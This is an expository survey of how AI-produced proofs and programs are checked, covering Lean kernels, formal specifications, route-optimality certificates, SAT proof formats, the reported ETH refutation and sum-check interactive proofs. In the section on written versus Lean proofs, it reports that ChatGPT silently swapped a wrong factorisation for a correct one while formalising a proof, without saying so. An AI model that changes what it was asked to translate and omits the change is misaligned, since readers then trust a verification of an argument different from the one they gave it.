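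The guarantee is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If the kernel has an error, that proof might be wrong, but this would matter only if the proof exploited the error and con-leche also had an error of its own. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also introduce mistakes. Con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche with a proof that it follows the same algorithm, reduces this risk because its compiler is unlikely to have the same error.

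Hales addresses whether the logic itself might be flawed. Mathematicians usually take set theory as their foundation, and a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a type theory like Lean's. Translating the type theory into set theory requires extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore imply a contradiction in set theory with those axioms, which would cause problems well beyond Lean.

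The software around the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a very short nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. The firm had found an error outside the kernel, in how Lean cuts up text. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers checked an exported file containing only the proof, so any harmful code in the original files couldn't interfere with the check.

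To accept a theorem from an AI system, a reader thus has to trust the formal statement and its definitions, the axioms, at least one of the checkers, and the computers that run them, but not the model that wrote the proof.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

An AI system that formalises a paper can prove the result by a different argument from the paper's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is correct. As an example, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying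 so, and produced a valid Lean proof.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One step of the written proof bounds the solution N⁻¹F of an equation in terms of a given function F. Let ‖F‖ₘ be the largest size reached by F and its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\|F\|_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

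C_m and K_m are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. It is evidently still enough for the final theorem, since the formal proof goes through. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound can't cite the Lean proof to support it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

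They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. That result concerns a method that must work for every text, so it doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what a particular theorem means. A guarantee for that theorem requires only this agreement.

Formalisation can still expose mistakes in a written proof, especially when the translator can't find another way to complete the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. A reviewer suggested formalising the argument in Lean. With AI agents doing most of the typing, Fukui got through every step but the last, which rested on a claim that the manuscript had never proved. An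 AI agent could repair the factorisation above because the correct one is easy to find, but no known proof could fill the gap in Fukui's argument.

### The case for human readers

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, teaching and using its proof. They concluded that formal verification could not replace this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument against OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and raise three objections.

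The first is that somebody has to check the definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F). It holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but not for a picture frame, where the result is 0. Mathematicians took about a century to define precisely which solids it covers. Buzzard's first question is about this same problem, and the objection is sound where nobody has answered that question. The objection has less force for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted its formal statement before the proof existed.

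DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. They include the language model's reasoning among the things a mathematician has to trust, but that is true only of the written papers. They cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence against the automated process, but these aren't evidence against Lean, because the withdrawn papers had no Lean code. The Collatz episode supports their concern better. They blame it on blind spots that the checkers shared, but de Moura traced the failure of Lean's kernel and nanoda to two unrelated errors. They also worry that a single false lemma in a shared library could let people prove anything. That danger is real, but Lean's users can now reduce it by rerunning several independent checkers on the whole library.

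Their last objection, which would stand even if every check were perfect, is that people learn from an unreadable proof only whether it passed, not why the theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton therefore don't count an unreadable machine-made argument as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede likewise argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible to people. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards his belief as essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

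Fukui replies that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about when the social work would happen. People now need to judge the formal statement before the proof and explain the theorem afterwards, while anyone can rerun the check in between. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has begun this process. A rewritten version about 150 times shorter appeared within five days, and a 265-page guide for human readers followed. Fukui's position seems stronger on whether a result is correct, which is what a user of a verified answer needs to know. It does not answer DeMillo and Lipton's point about understanding.

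### Proving programs correct

The same method applies to software. One proof can cover every input to a program, which testing cannot do. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Lean* that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. The new version passed the usual tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every input.

A proof about a program needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. Take a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. It starts with m equal to the first number, goes through the rest in order, and replaces m whenever it meets a larger number. The specification requires the result to be in the list and no number in the list to exceed it. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop:

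- After the first number, m is that number, so it is in the part read so far and nothing in that part exceeds it.
- If this holds after k numbers, it still holds after k + 1, whether or not the program replaces m.
- When the program has read the whole list, the invariant is exactly the specification.

These three steps cover lists of every length.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) compares three systems for such proofs. In Dafny and in Verus, which works with Rust programs, the user writes the specification and hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest. In Lean, the user has to build more of the proof step by step. Because of this automation, Dafny users must trust a large solver, unless the solver also produces a proof of unsatisfiability that a smaller program can check.

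### Rice's theorem and programs that come with proofs

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. This rules out the simpler approach of using a checker that always decides correctly whether a program meets its specification.

The reason is again the halting problem. Given any program p, let q be a program that first runs p, ignores the result, and then finds the largest number in its list by the method above. Then q is correct exactly when p stops, because otherwise q never returns an answer. A checker that could always determine whether q is correct could therefore determine whether p stops.

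A generator that supplies its own proof avoids much of this difficulty. The verifier only has to check that the proof is valid, rather than decide for itself whether the program is correct. It rejects any program whose proof is missing or invalid, even if the program is correct. The generator also chooses which program to write. Many programs find the largest number in a list, for example, and the generator needs to write only one that it can prove correct.

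Some correct programs have no proof of correctness. Given any program p, let r be a program meant to return the largest number in a list. It runs p for as many steps as the list has numbers, then returns the largest number if p is still running and a wrong answer otherwise. So r is correct on every list exactly when p never stops. If every correct program had a proof, we could find out whether p stops by running it while searching for a proof that r is correct, since eventually either p would stop or the search would find a proof. No procedure can settle this question for every program, so for some p, r is correct but has no proof. Such programs are artificial, but a useful program can be similarly hard to prove correct if its correctness depends on an open mathematical problem.

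### How often AI-written programs pass

AI systems do very well when someone else has supplied the program and the specification. DafnyBench is a set of 782 Dafny programs that need proof hints. AxDafny, a system that revises its attempts after each error message, verified 725 of them, or 92.7%, which is 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*).

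Success rates are much lower when a system has to turn a programming problem into verified code. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested their own system, VCG, on 687 Rust problems from the benchmark VeriContest, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 7.79% of attempts. The best earlier result was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, the model VCG uses, had scored 1.88% by itself with one attempt per problem. The comparison is rough because the systems had different numbers of attempts and different chances to repair mistakes.

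A high rate of verified programs may mean very little if the specifications are weak or missing. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another research group's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement about what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only matters such as whether the program stops. Only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Requirements can also be written directly in a program, so some of the others may still have been meaningfully verified.

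A specification can also be too weak to rule out incorrect programs. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and Dafny accepts the proof. The table shows which results different specifications allow for the list 5, 3, 7.

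| Specification | Results it allows for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| The result is zero or more | 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| No number in the list exceeds the result | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
| The result is in the list | 3, 5 or 7 |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it | 7 only |

VCG requires every proof to refer to the separate specification, but the specification can still be wrong. Of its verified programs, 11.5% on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on the VeriContest problems failed tests hidden from the system. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faulty tests or errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also produce such failures.

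Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends that people check the specification and leave the proof to the verifier. This is practical when the specification is as short as the one in the last row of the table. Software can help by testing the specification on results known to be wrong. A specification that accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, for example, fails this test immediately. VeriContest includes such a check, but it can find only the weaknesses that its examples expose.

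## Proving that no shorter route exists

A program can confirm that no number in a list exceeds 7 by reading the list. Confirming that no delivery route is shorter than a given one is much harder. Suppose a model outputs a round trip from a depot through 19 towns, with the claims that the route is under 500 km and that no other route is shorter. A verifier can check the first claim by making sure that the route visits every town and adding up 20 distances, but to check the second it has to rule out every other route.

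The towns can come in 19! orders, and each route appears twice, once in each direction. That leaves 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which would take nearly two years to examine at a billion a second. Sikka and Sikka use this example to argue that verifying a task is often harder than doing it. Without precomputed bounds or heuristics, they say, a verifier must compare the route with all the others. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route without bounds, heuristics or a comparison of every route. For each set of towns and each town t in the set, it stores the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits every town in the set and ends at t. It works up from small sets to large ones, trying each town that could come just before t. With n places, this takes at most n²·2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 places, which a computer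 can do in seconds.

With 60 places, the same method would take over 100,000 years at a billion steps a second. The best algorithms for the general problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time, according to Computational Complexity. On large maps, a verifier therefore needs help from the prover.

### What short certificates would imply

"Is this the shortest route?" is a coNP question, because a shorter route is a certificate for "no". A certificate for "yes" has to rule out every shorter route, and no known type of certificate is short for every map. Some similar claims do have short certificates. For example, 1,000,003 is prime because no number from 2 to 1,000,002 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a certificate whose length is polynomial in the prime's number of digits.

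A similar result for routes would have much larger consequences. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved in the 1970s that deciding whether a given route can be shortened is one of the hardest problems in NP. If every shortest route had a short certificate that it is shortest, every other true coNP claim would have a short certificate too, and NP would equal coNP. Goenka and Jhanwar point out in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (2026) that short certificates for the number of solutions of a logical formula would have the same consequence, because a count of zero means that no solution exists.

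If NP equalled coNP, a prover could show in one short message that every possible exam timetable has a clash. Short certificates would also exist for claims with several layers, such as "there are ten roads whose closure would leave no delivery route under 500 km". The prover would name the ten roads and add a certificate that the map without them has no such route. Finding the certificates might still take exponential time, because as far as anyone knows NP could equal coNP while P and NP differ.

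Most researchers doubt that NP equals coNP, though nobody has proved that they differ. If they were equal, then whenever exponentially many candidates all fail, there would be a short explanation of why, and decades of work have produced no such explanation for any of the hardest coNP problems. Equality would also mean that the extra layers in a claim like the one about closing roads make no difference, which most researchers find implausible.

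### Certificates for particular maps

Even if some shortest routes have no short certificate, the route that a user asks about may have one. One method is to give each place i a number r_i, which works like the radius of a disc around it. For every two places, the radii must not add up to more than the distance d_ij between them. Every route passes through each place once, arriving by one road and leaving by another, so adding up the distances along a route counts each radius twice:

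$$\text{length of route} = \sum d_{ij} \;\ge\; \sum (r_i + r_j) = 2\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n).$$

Suppose a model has to plan a route from a depot through four towns, with these distances in kilometres.

| Place | Radius | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 40 | 70 | 120 | 130 | 105 |
| A | 30 | | 90 | 120 | 130 |
| B | 60 | | | 110 | 150 |
| C | 50 | | | | 115 |
| D | 65 | | | | |

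The model returns the route depot–A–B–C–D–depot, which is 490 km long, together with the five radii. For each of the ten pairs of stops, the verifier checks that the two radii add up to no more than the distance between the stops. For the depot and B, 40 + 60 is at most 120. The five radii add up to 245 km, and every route is at least twice that long, so the verifier can conclude that no route is shorter than the model's without looking at the other 11.

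Choosing the best radii is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a sum under linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. On many maps, discs alone give a weak bound. Take two pairs of towns, with 10 km between the towns in each pair and 200 km between any two towns from different pairs. The best radii are 5 km each and prove only that a route takes at least 40 km, while the shortest takes 420 km. The prover can add a "moat" 190 km wide around one pair. Every route must cross it at least twice, which raises the bound by 380 km to 420 km. The moat is allowed because, for any two towns on opposite sides of it, the two radii and the moat's width add up to 200 km, which is no more than the distance between the towns.

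The best combination of discs and moats usually gives a lower bound within about 1% of the shortest route's length, but often doesn't equal it. To close the gap, a solver can add other inequalities that every route satisfies and split the problem into cases, such as routes that use a certain road and routes that don't. The certificate must include a good enough bound for every case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. David Applegate and colleagues used these methods to find a shortest route through 85,900 points that a laser had to visit on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The computation took over 136 years of processor time, and in 2009 the team published data and a program that let others check that the route is optimal.

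If a prover can't show that a route is the shortest, it can still prove a weaker claim. A lower bound of 480 km proves that a 490 km route is at most about 2% longer than the shortest, which may be enough for a delivery company.

### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

Many other coNP claims have the form "this logical formula has no solution". SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of *clauses* has a solution. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. *Resolution* is a proof system for showing that no solution exists. From "P or x" and "Q or not x", where P and Q stand for the rest of each clause, it derives "P or Q". Any solution of the two original clauses also satisfies the new one, because Q must be true if x is true, and P must be true if x is false. A proof that no solution exists, called a *refutation*,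 ends with the empty clause, which nothing satisfies. Here is a refutation of a formula with four clauses.

| Line | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
| 3 | not x or z | given |
| 4 | not x or not z | given |
| 5 | x | from 1 and 2 |
| 6 | not x | from 3 and 4 |
| 7 | empty clause | from 5 and 6 |

Every formula without a solution has a resolution refutation, but the refutation can be extremely long. The standard example comes from the pigeonhole principle, which is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and its clauses require each pigeon to sit in some hole and forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of this formula has exponential length. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi gave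 a simpler proof in 1996, which shows that a refutation needs at least about 2^(n/20) clauses once n is large. With 10,000 holes, the formula has about 500 billion clauses, and its shortest refutation has more than 10¹⁵⁰.

The simpler proof considers only arrangements in which n pigeons fill all the holes and one pigeon is left out. In these, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means that another pigeon is in hole j, so we can rewrite every clause without "not". The argument then has two parts:

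- Every refutation contains a very wide clause. For each clause, count how many pigeons must have a hole before the clause is certain to be true. This count is at most 1 for the given clauses and n + 1 for the empty clause, and a derived clause's count is at most the sum of those for the two clauses it comes from. So some clause has a count t between one third and two thirds of the pigeons. Take one of its t pigeons. Some arrangement that leaves this pigeon out makes the clause false. Now give it the hole of any pigeon outside the t. The clause becomes true, so it must contain the variable for this pigeon in that hole. There are t(n + 1 − t) such variables, at least about 2n²/9.
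- A small number of wide clauses can't be enough. Call a clause wide if it has at least n²/10 variables. Then some variable appears in at least a tenth of the wide clauses. Put that pigeon in that hole permanently. Those clauses become true and drop out, leaving a refutation for one pigeon and one hole fewer. If there were fewer than 2^(n/20) wide clauses, about n/3 repetitions would remove them all. But the smaller problem that remains still needs a wide clause, which is a contradiction.

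Haken's result is unconditional, but it applies only to resolution. In 1976 Stephen Cook gave polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle in *extended resolution*, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. In Lean, the principle follows from a short counting argument. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that NP and coNP differ if and only if every proof system has some true claims with no short proof.

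### Proofs from SAT solvers

Programs called SAT solvers can determine whether a solution exists for many practical formulas with millions of clauses. Most use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), in which the solver tries values for the variables and, whenever it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. If the formula has a solution, the solver prints it. If not, the solver can print its learned clauses as a proof in a format called DRAT.

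To check a new clause, the verifier assumes the clause is false and follows the immediate consequences. For the four-clause formula above, the DRAT proof has two lines, "x" and the empty clause. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true and clause 2 would force it to be false, so x must be true. With x true, clause 3 forces z to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, which confirms the empty clause. DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, if a simple test shows that adding them can't remove the last solution. Solvers can use this rule to introduce abbreviations, so Haken's bound doesn't apply to DRAT proofs. But ordinary CDCL solvers don't look for useful abbreviations, and they become very slow even on quite small pigeonhole formulas.

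The proofs can be enormous. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether we can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A single colouring proves that it is possible up to 7,824. The DRAT proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, though the team also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it. The proof is still far shorter than a check of every colouring, since there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ of them. As with a theorem in Lean, a person still has to check that the formula correctly expresses the colouring problem.

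### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP and NP ≠ coNP, some problems need more than polynomial time and some true claims need more than polynomially long certificates, but these assumptions don't determine how much more. For closer estimates, researchers have relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. The strong version, SETH, covers k-SAT, where each clause has at most k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT can't be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n). If SETH is true, trying all 2ⁿ settings is close to the best possible method for large k.

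AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both hypotheses in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, for any fixed k, in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot 2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} .$$

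This exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c above zero.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the method with a small example. The clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" have five solutions in common. To count them, the algorithm scores each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the results over all eight settings of the variables. It then replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + T·x₃, which changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃, so the problem splits into two separate parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this value and the slope there, −2, to work back to T = 0 and get 5. In a large formula, well-chosen values of T split the problem into many small parts, and most of the difficulty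 is in computing the slopes and handling the few links that remain.

These algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two methods tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL. Simpler proofs of the refutation have followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that John D. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

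### Which claims lost their support

Some claims that depended on ETH are now false, and others have only lost their justification.

| Claim | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time | ETH | False |
| For large k, proofs that a k-SAT formula has no solution take nearly 2ⁿ time to check | A version of SETH for verification | False |
| Finding k mutual friends among n people needs about n^(ck) time | ETH | Open |
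| With straight-line distances on a flat map, finding the shortest route needs 2^(c√n) time | ETH | Open |
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest route on every map | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Some shortest routes have no short certificate | NP ≠ coNP | Unaffected |
| Resolution refutations of the pigeonhole principle are exponentially long | No unproved assumption | Proved |

The new algorithms also speed up problems that translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), these include finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. Problems whose solution has to be connected resist this kind of translation, because the natural encoding takes about n log n variables. The same obstacle arises for delivery routes if the formula records each town's position in the route with log n bits.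 Putting N = n log n into the new exponent gives

$$\frac{N\log\log N}{\sqrt{\log N}} \approx n\,\sqrt{\log n}\;\log\log n ,$$

which is more than n, so the Held–Karp method remains faster.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the lost estimates survive in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990: no algorithm solves every formula of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor below any fixed power of n. If a problem's instances are about the square of the size of the 3-SAT formulas they encode, the hypothesis rules out exponents such as n^0.49. This applies to shortest routes on a flat map, where an algorithm could still improve on √n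 in the exponent, but only by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n.

In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026), Molter discusses a new hypothesis of Szeider's that would restore the old estimate for the friends problem. Molter also recovers many other bounds from the weaker assumption that no algorithm finds k mutual friends in a running time whose exponent on n is the same for every k.

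The refutation raises the question of how far to trust the remaining assumptions. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed in ETH and P ≠ NP. One reason for both was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. He considered another reason for P ≠ NP better: a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He wished for a similar theorem about ETH but doubted that one was possible. NP ≠ coNP does have this kind of support, since short certificates that a route is shortest would give short certificates for every coNP claim. This is a reason to trust it more than ETH, although it doesn't prove that NP ≠ coNP.

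Results like Haken's don't depend on any of these beliefs, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations of such beliefs show why these results are important. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a similar bound for random 3-SAT formulas. With enough clauses per variable, such formulas almost always have no solution, and their resolution refutations almost always have length exponential in n. Their theorem still holds, so the new algorithms must do something that resolution can't do efficiently.

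### Checking a count with random choices

For verification, the strong hypothesis had failed ten years earlier, provided that the verifier may make random choices. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, showed how a prover can certify the number of solutions of a formula with n variables in a single message of about 2^(n/2) bits. The verifier needs about 2^(n/2) steps, leaving out smaller factors. With 60 variables, 2ⁿ is about a billion billion and 2^(n/2) is about a billion. The check works as follows:

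1. Split the variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) settings of the first half has some number of solutions in the second half, and the total count is the sum of these numbers.
2. Translate the formula into additions and multiplications. This defines a single polynomial R that takes these numbers as its values at 2^(n/2) agreed points. The prover sends a polynomial Q and claims that it equals R.
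3. The verifier picks a random point r, computes R(r) directly from the formula and rejects if Q(r) is different. Computing R at one point requires only a sum over the settings of the second half.
4. If the values agree, the verifier evaluates Q at all the agreed points and adds up the results.

Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points. If the verifier chooses r at random from a set a million times larger than D, a false Q passes with probability at most one in a million, whoever the prover is. A verified count of zero proves that the formula has no solution. The straightforward prover still does about 2ⁿ work, so only the verifier saves work.

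Williams also discussed the hypothesis that, for large k, a verifier without randomness needs nearly 2ⁿ time to check a proof that a k-SAT formula has no solution. The 2026 algorithms refute this too, because a verifier can ignore the proof and solve the formula itself in less time. But they require a fixed limit on clause length. Brunner and colleagues note that whether any algorithm improves on 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent is still open for clauses of unlimited length. Williams's check covers many such formulas, without the enormous hidden constants of the new algorithms. Similar checks take cⁿ time, for some c below 2, to certify the number of round trips that visit every town on a road map exactly once.

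All these running times are exponential. A verifier that can ask the prover a series of random questions can check the number of solutions in polynomial time, so interaction can replace the missing short certificate. The honest prover in the classical protocol takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Goenka and Jhanwar use the new algorithms to reduce this to 2^(O(n/√log n)) for 3-SAT formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n, without changing the verifier or its soundness.

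## Interactive proofs with AI agents as provers

A verifier that asks random questions can check some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. One such claim is that two *graphs*, networks of points joined by lines, are not *isomorphic*, meaning that no renaming of the points of one produces the other. If the graphs are isomorphic, a prover can show it by sending the renaming, and the verifier checks each line. Proving that they are not isomorphic requires ruling out all n! renamings of n points, and no known kind of certificate does this briefly for every pair of graphs.

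### Telling two graphs apart

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, G₀ or G₁.
2. It renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H.
3. The prover names the graph that H came from, and the verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

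Suppose G₀ is a ring of six points and G₁ is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. If the verifier sends a graph H with the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2, the prover finds two triangles and answers G₁. With thousands of points, working out which graph H came from may take a lot of computation. But if G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, H is a renamed copy of only one of them, so a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly.

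If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover's claim is false and computing power doesn't help. A random renaming of G₀ produces each possible H with the same probability as a random renaming of G₁, so H contains no information about the coin. Any prover is right with probability exactly 1/2, and the chance of 20 right answers in 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier can also send all 20 graphs at once, because together they still contain no information about the coins.

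The protocol needs both randomness and secrecy. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the conversation in advance, and that text would be an ordinary certificate. If it could see the coin, it could name the chosen graph. But secrecy isn't essential in general. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees every coin toss as soon as the verifier makes it.

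### The sum-check protocol

To check the number of solutions of a formula, a verifier needs a way to check very long sums. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol* for this around 1990. For example, the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is 3. A verifier could add these four numbers itself, but with 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ values to add.

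The protocol works modulo a prime, here 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. For example, 160 becomes 59. After claiming a value for the sum, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable T. T takes the place of x₁, and the polynomial adds up g over the 0/1 values of x₂:

$$g_1(T) = g(T,0) + g(T,1) = T + 2T = 3T .$$

The verifier checks that the values at T = 0 and T = 1 add up to the claimed sum. It then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for x₁. The value g₁(r₁) becomes the new claim, and the next round deals with x₂ in the same way. When no variables are left, the verifier computes g at the random point itself. The table shows these steps for an honest prover and for one who claims the sum is 4.

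| Step | Honest prover, claiming 3 | Dishonest prover, claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a polynomial for x₁ | 3T | 2T + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed | 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed |
| Verifier picks r₁ = 20 | new claim is 60 | new claim is 41 |
| Prover sends a polynomial for x₂ | 20T + 20 | T + 20 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 20 + 40 = 60, as claimed | 20 + 21 = 41, as claimed |
| Verifier picks r₂ = 7 | final claim is 59 | final claim is 27 |
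| Verifier computes g(20, 7) = 59 | accept | reject |

The dishonest prover can't send 3T, because 0 + 3 is not 4. Any other degree-1 polynomial agrees with 3T at no more than one value of T. For 2T + 1, that value is T = 1. If the verifier had picked r₁ = 1, the new claim would have been the true value, 3, and the prover could have passed by sending correct polynomials from then on. After any other choice, the prover has to defend a false claim in the second round. It must again send a wrong polynomial, and T + 20 agrees with the correct 20T + 20 only at T = 0. Each round gives the prover at most one chance in 101, so it escapes detection with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. The verifier must choose r₁ after receiving the polynomial. Otherwise the prover could pick a wrong polynomial that agrees with 3T at r₁.

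Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, proves the general bound by induction on the number of variables. For n variables, degree at most d in each and arithmetic modulo a prime p,

$$\Pr(\text{verifier accepts a false sum}) \le \frac{nd}{p} .$$

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formally proves a bound of the same form and notes that the verifier must check the degree of each polynomial. Without this check, the dishonest prover could send 3T + 1 − T¹⁰⁰. Modulo 101, T¹⁰⁰ is 1 for every T except 0, so this polynomial is 1 at T = 0 and equals 3T everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 4, and the prover would escape detection unless r₁ were 0.

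MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) explain why the prover has to send polynomials. Suppose it sent only two numbers in each round, the partial sums for 0 and for 1, and the verifier continued with one of them at random. The prover could then lie about one number each time, and the verifier would catch it only by picking the false one in all n rounds, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A wrong low-degree polynomial, by contrast, differs from the correct one at almost every point.

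### From formulas to IP = PSPACE

To use sum-check on a logical formula, the verifier translates the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Formula | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x and y | xy |
| x or y | x + y − xy |

For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z)" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz). This product is 1 for the formula's four solutions and 0 for the other four settings, so its sum over all eight is the number of solutions. At other inputs, the product has values with no logical meaning, such as 92 modulo 101 at x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5. The protocol needs these values because the verifier's random numbers are rarely 0 or 1.

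For a formula with n variables and m clauses of up to three variables each, Goenka and Jhanwar require a prime p larger than 2ⁿ, because two different counts could have the same remainder modulo a smaller prime. The soundness error is at most 3m/p, and the verifier's work is proportional to n + m. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the error is below one in 10²⁷. The protocol can also prove that the count is zero, meaning the formula is unsatisfiable, so every true coNP claim has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

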